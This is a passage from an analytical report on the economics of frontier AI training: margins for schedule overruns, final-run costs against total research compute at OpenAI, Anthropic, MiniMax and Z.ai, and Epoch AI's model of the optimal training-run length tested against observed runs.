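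*EngGPT2* reports that midtraining, like post-training, took many days but few GPU-hours. It ran for a week on only 64 chips and used 12,000 GPU-hours, while the long-document phase took about 20 hours. If the stages ran one after another, main pretraining took only 23 of the roughly 41 days. A percentage margin on pretraining would not cover the remaining days, so a planner has to schedule each stage separately.

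The hours reported for a finished model can also be a small part of what the project reserved. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers models built by further training the original Apertus models, reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours in logged production runs, while the project's allocation was 9 million. The 2 million figure excludes post-training, evaluation, experiments, idle reservations and some training phases missing from the log.

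### How much to add

For a team that has already run the same software on the same cluster, a reasonable margin is 15 to 20 per cent on top of the ideal duration. This is consistent with overruns of 17 per cent for Llama and 7 per cent for SmolLM3, or 25 per cent including SmolLM3's failed first attempt. For a team new to its cluster, about 50 per cent is reasonable, in line with Apertus. OPT's overrun was larger, at 65 to 85 per cent, but recovery software has improved since. If the ideal duration is 60 days, the experienced team would book about 70 days and the new team about 90.

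The margin applies to an MFU measured on steps that ran normally. An average speed over a whole finished run, including stoppages, already reflects the losses, so adding the margin would count them twice.

A developer can also hold spare chips. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team training K2, a 65-billion-parameter open model, used 60 servers and kept four more ready. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team swapped in a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The spares added 7 per cent to the chip count, and the budget has to include them even though they would not shorten a run without hardware problems.

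These margins come from runs that produced a model worth releasing. Developers seldom report on runs they abandon, so the record probably understates how badly a schedule can go wrong. The record also lacks closed models. Epoch AI's list of run lengths, which covers all kinds of AI model, has 28 entries from 2023, ten from 2024, three from 2025 and none from 2026. Delays in updating the list may explain part of the decline.

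Even a disclosed figure may be too coarse to help. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pretraining, asks for duration and hardware hours to one significant figure. At that precision, Llama's ideal 26.4 million GPU-hours and its actual 30.84 million both round to 30 million.

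## What company accounts show about the whole budget

Breakdowns can make a training run 50% longer, but the work around the run adds far more to the total cost. The $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the official training run. Three companies that Epoch AI has examined spent between three and ten times as much on compute for experiments and other research as on the final training runs that produced their released models.

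### Three prices for one run

A developer can price a training run by what the chips would cost to rent, by the value its own chips lose during the run, or by what the whole cluster costs to buy. The table applies all three methods to Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on up to 16,384 H100s. The prices are illustrative, not Meta's. The calculations assume that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, is worth nothing after four years, and draws 1.4 kilowatts at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

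| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud rental | 30.84 million hours × $2 | $62 million |
| Depreciation and electricity | 30.84 million hours × ($1.14 + $0.11) | $39 million |
| Up-front purchase | 16,384 chips × $40,000 | $655 million |

A developer without chips has to budget for the rental price. Depreciation is the cost to an owner that keeps its chips busy for all four years. If the chips sit idle half the time, depreciation per useful hour doubles to $2.28, which is more than the rent.

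The purchase price limits who can build such a cluster, because the owner needs the money before training starts. Epoch AI notes that the largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project.

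A long lease falls between renting and buying. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic avoids paying for the data centres up front but takes on much of an owner's risk, since it owes the rent even if it has too little work for the chips.

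### How fast the cost of a final run has grown

The main study of training costs over time is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), in which Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the cost of 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each final run, they multiplied the chip-hours by a depreciated hardware cost, added 23 per cent for the network that links the servers, then added the cost of energy. They took the type and number of chips and the length of the run from developers or credible press reports, and estimated what they could not find. Costs for Google's models are less certain because Google makes its own chips, called TPUs, and the team had to estimate their production cost.

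The cost of a final run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), doubling about every nine and a half months. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubles the cost estimates on average but changes the annual growth factor only slightly, to 2.6.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Such a projection soon becomes imprecise, because over three years costs grow 14-fold at the central rate, but 8-fold at the low end of the interval and 30-fold at the high end.

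For GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra, the team also counted the cost of experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the total, staff pay (including company shares) 29 to 49 per cent, and energy 2 to 6 per cent. A budget based only on GPU-hours can therefore leave out a third or more of the cost of developing a model.

### The final run's share of research compute

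Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with a company's total spending on research compute. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models the company never releases. The last column of the table multiplies their shares by the total spending.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
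| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their filings disclose what they spent on research compute. The filings do not give the cost of individual models, so Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute in Epoch AI's database, using the same formula that converts FLOP to GPU-hours and dollars. Because a company pays for training some months before a release, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

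Neither company disclosed the MFU or the hourly price that the formula requires, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation. They drew an MFU and a price at random from plausible ranges, calculated the cost of the final runs, and repeated this 50,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. For pretraining, the middle 80 per cent of MFU draws run from 15 to 35 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent of price draws run from $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

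Across these ranges, the estimated cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run on H800s varies from $1.2 million (high MFU, low price) to $5.6 million (low MFU, high price). Each draw uses one MFU and one price for all of a company's models, on the assumption that both depend mostly on the market and the period. As a result, errors in the cost estimates for different models do not cancel out. If MFU and price vary independently, they alone produce a 90 per cent interval whose upper bound is about four times its lower bound.

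Another problem is that the article's main text and appendix give different ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoint of each range, the same amount of reinforcement learning costs about three times as much with the appendix's lower figures as with the main text's. Using the appendix's figures would raise the final runs' share, especially for models with a lot of post-training.

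The largest single uncertainty is Hailuo 02, a video model for which MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate the compute. Denain and Wu put its cost between $5 million and $51 million, or 4 to 36 per cent of MiniMax's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That figure is a lower bound, because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

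OpenAI's figure is based on weaker evidence, since it comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. According to Epoch AI, the reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research spending spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research compute spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the spending was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8 per cent. Most of the $480 million for final runs appears to be for GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from the size of its cluster, its duration and an hourly price. Even with the high value for all three, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion total.

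Z.ai's filing covers computing services bought from other companies but not research on its own hardware, so its true share is probably below 12.3 per cent. The shares are also of spending, and a final run's share of the FLOP is larger. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. For example, if a final run takes 10 per cent of the spending and everything else runs at half its MFU, the final run accounts for 18 per cent of the FLOP.

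None of these errors is likely to make the final run the main expense at any of the three companies. Apertus 1.5, a much smaller open project, had a similar gap between its logged production runs and its allocation. Multiplying a forecast for the final run by five to ten gives a developer a more realistic research compute budget than adding a margin for failures.

### What it costs to catch up

A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some of this research. It can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff, or learn from a release that an approach works. If so, followers should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than leaders do.

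MiniMax fits this prediction. It spent about $3.40 on other research compute for every dollar it spent on final runs, compared with $9.40 at OpenAI. Z.ai spent $7.10, which is closer to OpenAI's figure than to MiniMax's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because there are only three data points, each with a wide margin of error.

MiniMax's higher share is also open to doubt, because it depends on the uncertain Hailuo estimate and because Epoch AI's figures for the company's spending are hard to reconcile. Denain and Wu give $141 million of research compute for the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the last three of those quarters. If the second figure is right, the four-quarter total must be above $141 million and the share below 22.6 per cent.

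Even if followers save on research, they may not save enough to offset their smaller compute budgets. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and considers whether better ideas, copying or distillation could make up for such a gap.

Small laboratories have less compute, which gives them a reason to try risky methods that save it, and DeepSeek has produced several such methods. But large laboratories can test more ideas and pay more for talent, and some methods save more compute on larger runs. Epoch AI therefore expects new ideas to help the leading laboratories at least as much as the small ones.

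Others can copy a new model quickly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a follower that knew the full method on release day would have to train its own model. If that takes three months and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the leader will have 41 per cent more compute than it had at release by the time the follower finishes.

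Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI considers it the most promising of the three and thinks it could plausibly cut the compute needed several-fold. It can take little data. DeepSeek used roughly 4 billion tokens to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Those exchanges might amount to 100 billion tokens or more.

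Smaller distilled models perform worse than larger ones. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well mainly on the benchmarks their developers targeted, and a leading company can keep its best model private so that others cannot distill it. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute but does not close it.

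More recent evidence fits that view. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best model with downloadable weights on its cybersecurity index, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A follower can evidently stay within months of the frontier on a much smaller budget, at least in cybersecurity. It is less clear how much of the saving comes from skipping research and how much from distillation.

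### Spending in 2026

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 compute budget was therefore about $17 billion, or about half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in total that year. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) takes that total from the Financial Times. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion. In 2026, it is on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

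Anthropic's figures are more reliable because the company has filed to sell shares in the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, compared with $2.334 billion in the same months of 2025. Forlini gives the second-quarter figure, and subtracting it from the half-year total gives the first quarter. The third-quarter figure comes from Epoch AI.

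| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | nearly $10 billion | $17.0 billion |

Epoch AI calculates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which spent $433 million in 2023, and threefold at OpenAI. Both rates exceed the 2.4-fold annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found for single training runs. But the periods differ, and company totals include the cost of serving customers, so the comparison does not show that final runs are a shrinking share of the budget.

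If OpenAI splits its $50 billion evenly between research and serving customers, as it did in 2025, and still spends a tenth of the research half on final runs, the year's final runs will cost roughly $2.5 billion in total. At MiniMax's share, they would cost roughly $5.7 billion. The projection of a billion-dollar run by 2027 therefore looks plausible, although both shares come from earlier years.

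The price of compute also depends on how far ahead a developer books it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute spending. This was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. A developer that underestimates the length of a run may have to buy the extra weeks of compute at these higher prices.

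Booking early also carries a risk, because the developer must forecast its needs years in advance. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by early November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The company expects its dedicated data centres to replace expensive short-term capacity as they open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI raised the compute target it gave investors from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). That 43 per cent rise in five months is larger than the error in most forecasts of a single run's duration.

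### Experiments, final runs and customers

A developer can use the same chips to test ideas, train the next model or answer customers' requests. The table shows how much of the compute spending for these purposes went to research, counting final training runs as research. The exact shares come from dividing Epoch AI's estimates, and those for OpenAI and for Anthropic in 2025 rest on press reports.

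| Company and period | Research share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than half |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% |

The share of compute that goes to R&D tends to be lower at companies with more customers. Anthropic is a partial exception in 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so each dollar of compute that served customers brought in more than $5 on average. When customers want more than the company can supply, research is expensive because it uses chips that could be earning revenue, and experiments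 earn nothing until they improve a model.

Demand for compute probably exceeded supply in 2026. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026), the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold, with the caveat that the two are hard to compare. Better chips and software ease the shortage somewhat. In Epoch AI's data, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

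Customers also pay for the research. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. If a company moved chips from serving customers to training so that it could finish a model sooner, it would reduce the income that pays for its next cluster.

A final training run uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used half of them for research, a final run on 100,000 would occupy about 12 per cent of the research chips, and one on 300,000 would occupy about 35 per cent. The larger run would finish sooner, but until then it would leave fewer chips for testing the next model's recipe.

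Shifting work between chips can be hard. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and the software that assigns work to them took years of investment to build. Anthropic also rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves. Its prospectus warns that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", in which case Anthropic might have to wait for chips even if it had the money for a training run.

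## When to start and how long to train

A developer with a budget and a target date has to choose when to start training. Starting now leaves more time to train before that date, but waiting lets the developer buy faster chips for the same money and use better training methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022, last revised May 2026) uses this trade-off to derive a formula for the longest run worth planning.

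### The best start before a fixed deadline

In the simplest version, a developer has a fixed sum of money and a deadline T. At time S it spends all the money on chips, and it uses those chips until the deadline. If H(S) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at the start, then

compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

Hardware improves at a steady rate g, so H(S) = H₀ × e^(gS), where H₀ is the speed a dollar buys today. The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much speed each year, g is about 0.30.

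Delaying the start by a day makes the chips slightly faster, by a fraction g × (one day), and shortens the run by one day out of T − S. Early on, the run is so long that losing a day hardly matters, and waiting pays. Close to the deadline, each lost day is a large part of the run. The derivative of compute per dollar with respect to S is H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when

T − S = 1 ÷ g

The best training length depends only on g, the rate at which hardware improves. The budget doesn't affect it, and neither does the deadline, as long as the deadline is more than 1 ÷ g away.

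Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years. This gives g = 0.281 and a best training length of 3.6 years. The table shows their example of a developer that spends $1 billion on chips and has to finish by 2030.

| Start | Years of training | Speed per dollar, billion FLOP per second | Total compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8 | 63 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
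| 2024 | 6 | 110 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Mid-2026 | 3.6 | 219 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 2 | 340 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 1 | 450 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |

Starting about two and a half years early or a year and a half late costs only about 15 per cent of the compute. In general, if L* is the best length, a run of length L achieves this share of the maximum:

(L ÷ L*) × e^(1 − L ÷ L*)

The formula gives a good reason not to train for longer than the best length, 1 ÷ g, since a longer run takes more time and delivers less. It gives only a weak reason to train for that long, because a run of half the length gets 82 per cent of the maximum and a run of a third gets 65 per cent.

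### Better methods and growing budgets

Training methods improve as well, and a developer largely fixes its recipe when the run begins. Sevilla and colleagues treat a better recipe as extra compute. Their figure for algorithmic progress comes from a 2020 study, which found that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is 1.7-fold a year, or a rate of 0.541. Because the two improvements multiply each other, their rates add up, and the best length becomes

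1 ÷ (0.281 + 0.541) = 1.2 years

The 2020 study measured the rate of progress in image recognition, not language models. Sevilla and colleagues call this rate their biggest uncertainty and suspect it is too low.

Budgets also grow, so a developer that waits may have more money to spend. When the article appeared, the compute used in large training runs was doubling every 6.3 months, much faster than chips were improving. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the difference to investment growing 2.8-fold a year (a continuous annual rate of 1.03). Accounting for growth in both hardware and budgets gives a best training length of 9.1 months, and including algorithmic progress shortens it to 6.5 months.

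These two results assume that the developer buys all its chips on the first day. A company whose budget is growing would probably keep buying, and it could save the state of a run and resume it on a larger or newer cluster. For that case, Sevilla and colleagues add up the compute from the first purchase and from every later one:

compute = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

I is the money available at a given time, I′ is the rate at which new money arrives, and the integral runs from S to T. The developer uses chips bought at time u until the deadline T, so each purchase is weighted by T − u.

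Growing budgets are no longer a reason to wait, because the new money will buy chips for the run whether or not it has begun. The budget growth terms cancel out of the derivative, leaving only the hardware rate, so the best length is again 3.6 years.

Algorithmic progress shortens the optimal training run further. Chips added partway through a run still use the training recipe chosen at the start, so money spent later would achieve more in a newer run. The May 2026 revision added this case. The equation has no exact algebraic solution, but solving it numerically gives an optimal length of 10.2 months.

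| What improves with time | New chips during the run? | Longest run worth planning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

Parts of the article still give results from before two corrections, including a limit of under three months for the last case.

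Sevilla and colleagues expect even these durations to be too long. Their model assumes smooth, predictable progress, but real developers do not know what next year's chips or methods will be like. That uncertainty is a reason not to commit a cluster to one recipe for a long time, as are breakdowns and bugs, which the model also leaves out.

### The 2025 update

In 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the limit with newer rates. It put hardware price-performance at 1.35 times a year and algorithmic progress at 3 times a year:

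g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40

best length = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of 2 to 6 per year. The range for hardware is only 1.25 to 1.47.

The hardware rate may have risen since then. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, grew 1.49-fold a year for chips sold between 2023 and the end of 2025. The table shows the results of the same calculation for both hardware rates and a range of rates of algorithmic progress.

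| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length, hardware at 1.35 times a year | Best length, hardware at 1.49 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (the 2022 figure) | 14.3 months | 12.8 months |
| 2 times | 12.1 months | 11.0 months |
| 3 times | 8.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 6 times | 5.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 times | 4.6 months | 4.4 months |

Using the newer hardware figure shortens the best run length by about two and a half weeks when algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and by less when they improve faster. Raising algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year shortens it by about four months. The lower rows became more relevant in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster, as Cotra and Denain describe.

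Epoch AI left growing budgets out of the update because a developer can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. In the 2022 model, this cancelled the effect of growing budgets only if algorithms did not improve. The case added in May 2026 shows that budgets do matter when algorithms improve. Cottier and colleagues estimated that budgets for final training runs grow 2.4-fold a year. Using that figure and the update's rates in the equation for that case gives 6.9 months, so on Epoch AI's own assumptions, 8.6 months is probably too long by a month or two.

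### A test on 95 training runs

The model includes an arithmetic claim, that longer runs waste money, and a behavioural claim, that developers choose the length of a run to get the most compute per dollar. In 2023, students mentored by Epoch AI researchers tested both. They started with 746 training runs from Epoch AI's records, but most entries lacked a length, and only 95 had enough information to use.

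The longest of those runs took six months, which was within every limit the students considered except the strictest, 5.4 months. They calculated that limit assuming that algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year. With the article's own rates, the strictest limit is 6.5 months, and the run falls within it.

Runs longer than 8.6 months have since appeared in Epoch AI's list. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play a video game, trained for 296 days, and DreamerV3, another game-playing system, trained for 272. The longest run for a language model on the list is 180 days, for Falcon-180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates.

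The evidence was much weaker for the claim that developers time their runs to catch better hardware. If they did, they should have been using new chips. In the 95 runs, the chips had been on the market for 2.54 years on average, and the best available hardware could have given developers about twice the speed per dollar. In the runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the chips were three years old on average.

The model also implies that longer runs use slower chips, because the developer has to buy them earlier. The students looked for this pattern among runs from the same year and found it only in 2016, for which they had four runs.

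The students also found that longer runs achieved more FLOP per dollar. Among runs of more than 100 hours, length explained 85 per cent of the variation. The students charged each run the full purchase price of its chips, so using the same chips for twice as long automatically doubled the FLOP per dollar. Longer training would not have brought such a consistent gain if developers had already been choosing the model's optimal length, so the correlation shows that most runs were far shorter than that. It doesn't show that developers were wasting money, because they could use the chips for something else afterwards.

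The students also wrote to researchers who train models, but many did not reply or said they could not discuss the subject. Members of EleutherAI's online community answered that progress in hardware and software is too hard to predict for anyone to plan a run around it. The students were more than 95 per cent confident that the model does not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and 85 per cent confident that this would remain true. They still considered the upper limits plausible, and from the data alone they proposed a rough limit of six months for runs before 2030.

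### Renting, reusing and new chip generations

The model includes the price of the chips in the cost of a single run, as if the developer bought them only for that run. A developer who rents chips instead pays by the GPU-hour, so a given number of GPU-hours costs the same whether the run takes a week or a year. Because rental prices per unit of compute fall over time, the cheapest plan is to wait until just before the deadline and rent a very large number of chips, up to the point where the efficiency lost by using a bigger cluster outweighs the savings from waiting longer.

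Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to a developer that rents a small part of the available capacity. The largest developers are in a different position because few providers have spare clusters as large as they need. A company that signs multi-year leases, as Anthropic does, faces much the same choice as an owner.

An owner can reuse its chips for later training runs. Epoch AI measured how long each type of chip remained in use for frontier models, which it defined as the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the five retired types released in 2017 or later, the median time from the chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, long enough for almost a dozen consecutive four-month runs. This also makes the old chips in the 2023 test less surprising, since developers were probably using the clusters they already had.

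If a developer already has the chips, the only gain from starting later is better algorithms. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the best training length is then 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or 10.9 months instead of 8.6. Reusing chips therefore raises the limit on training length but does not remove it. A long run also keeps the chips from being used for experiments and customers, which favors a shorter run.

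The third objection is that hardware does not improve along a smooth curve. New chips arrive every year or two, and most runs are too short to span a release, so delaying the start by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. In Epoch AI's price data, the H100's performance per dollar rose by only about 12 per cent between the first quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024. By the second quarter of 2025, Nvidia's newer GB300 offered 2.6 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 had nine months earlier. These figures use the chips' peak ratings, so the gain in a real training run could be quite different.

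A developer that is about to buy chips should therefore find out when the next generation will be available, and give little weight to the average rate of improvement. The jumps between generations matter less for the length of a run. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold grew by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, the best length for a run is 10.4 months at the first rate and 6.7 months at the second. The jumps therefore change the best length by about two months either way, which supports the view of Sevilla and colleagues that smoothing them out does little harm.

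### Improvement against delay

The analysis also assumes a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues concede that developers are often willing to wait for a better model, but argue that competition produces the same result anyway. Many companies start runs at different times, so the most compute-intensive release in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length.

That argument is unconvincing because the companies have different budgets. Results fall so slowly on either side of the best training length that differences in budget easily outweigh differences in timing. A company that trains for half the best length can make up the difference with a budget 21 per cent larger.

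Replying later to the 2023 test, Sevilla said he still considers the argument sound as an upper limit. He expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have recently. But he does not think developers use it to plan. As he understands it, they mainly weigh how much the model is still improving against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later.

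This consideration favours much shorter runs. Extending a run from three months to six doubles its compute. On the invented loss curve used earlier to explain forecasts from pilot runs, that removes about 10 per cent of the loss above the floor. The developer has to decide whether this improvement is worth reaching customers three months later, perhaps after a competitor has released something better.

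By contrast, shortening the run loses little effective compute in the model. When the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run that ends on the same date gets 67 per cent of the maximum effective compute from the same spending on chips, and a four-month run gets 79 per cent. Even a small commercial penalty for tying up the cluster could justify the shorter run.

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next AI model for reasons that the model does not include. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in November, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from Amodei's essay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve that system's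 alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The model can be used to estimate roughly what the delay would change. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, waiting six weeks makes each unit of compute about 13 per cent more effective, provided that the company adds the improvements to its training recipe. A run of unchanged length would end six weeks later and produce a somewhat better model. If Anthropic instead kept the original finishing date for a run planned at four months, it would have about 2.6 months left, and the run would use about a quarter less effective compute. Anthropic has not published the planned length, so the four months are only an illustration.

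### Whether runs are getting longer

Training runs that get longer every year must eventually reach the limit. Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable AI models of all kinds have lengthened 1.2-fold a year since 2010. Its 2025 update found faster growth for frontier language models, at 1.4-fold a year with a 90 per cent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch AI fitted this exponential trend to 38 models released after 2020 that had an estimated training time and were among the five largest by training compute when they came out.

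At that rate, training runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027. Both the trend and the limit are uncertain, and combining their ranges gives an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Sevilla's reply used a slower rate of about 1.3-fold a year and started from the roughly 90 days that large runs such as Llama 3's took. On those assumptions, runs would reach nine months only by the end of the decade.

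Such a trend describes the average over several years and can hide a change near the end of that period. The table compares some of the run lengths in Epoch AI's list with a line that grows 1.4-fold a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027.

| Model and developer | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Length, days | Trend, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 | 25 |
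| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 38 | 42 |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 | 47 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 82 |
| Mistral Large, Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 89 |
| Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 102 |
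| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 123 |

Nearly all the growth in run length came before 2023. The only language models on the list trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP are in the last six rows, and their runs all took between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time. Six runs are a small sample, and some of the lengths, including GPT-4's, are outside estimates. The list is also inconsistent about stoppages, as OPT's 33 days show. But only large errors, all in the same direction, could hide a 1.4-fold annual increase over two years.

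Most of the long runs after 2022 were by developers with less compute. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days and used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninetieth of Grok 3's total. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025, trained for 133 days, close to the trend line. It used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute. These developers probably trained for longer to make up for having smaller clusters.

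Frontier developers have not published how long their 2026 training runs took. The trend implies about seven months for a run that ended in late 2026, but the little evidence available suggests a much shorter time. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. gw also gives a gap of five to six months between two of OpenAI's pretrained models, Spud, from about March 2026, and the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

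If OpenAI started the second run only after finishing the first, the second could have lasted no longer than that gap. gw thinks the runs may have overlapped, in which case the second could have lasted longer. The comment relies on unnamed outside estimates, and its figure for the gap comes partly from the labels on an OpenAI chart. But it agrees with the table, and together they make it more likely than not that the largest runs of 2026 took about as long as GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still lists longer training as one of three sources of growth in training compute, but this covers the whole period since 2020.

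If so, the largest runs will probably not reach an 8.6-month limit by May 2027. An 8.6-month run finishing that month would have had to start in August or September 2026. Run lengths could also reach the limit if the limit falls, since faster algorithmic progress shortens the best run. But with hardware improving 1.35-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 15-fold a year to bring the limit down to four months.

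## How training plans shape release dates

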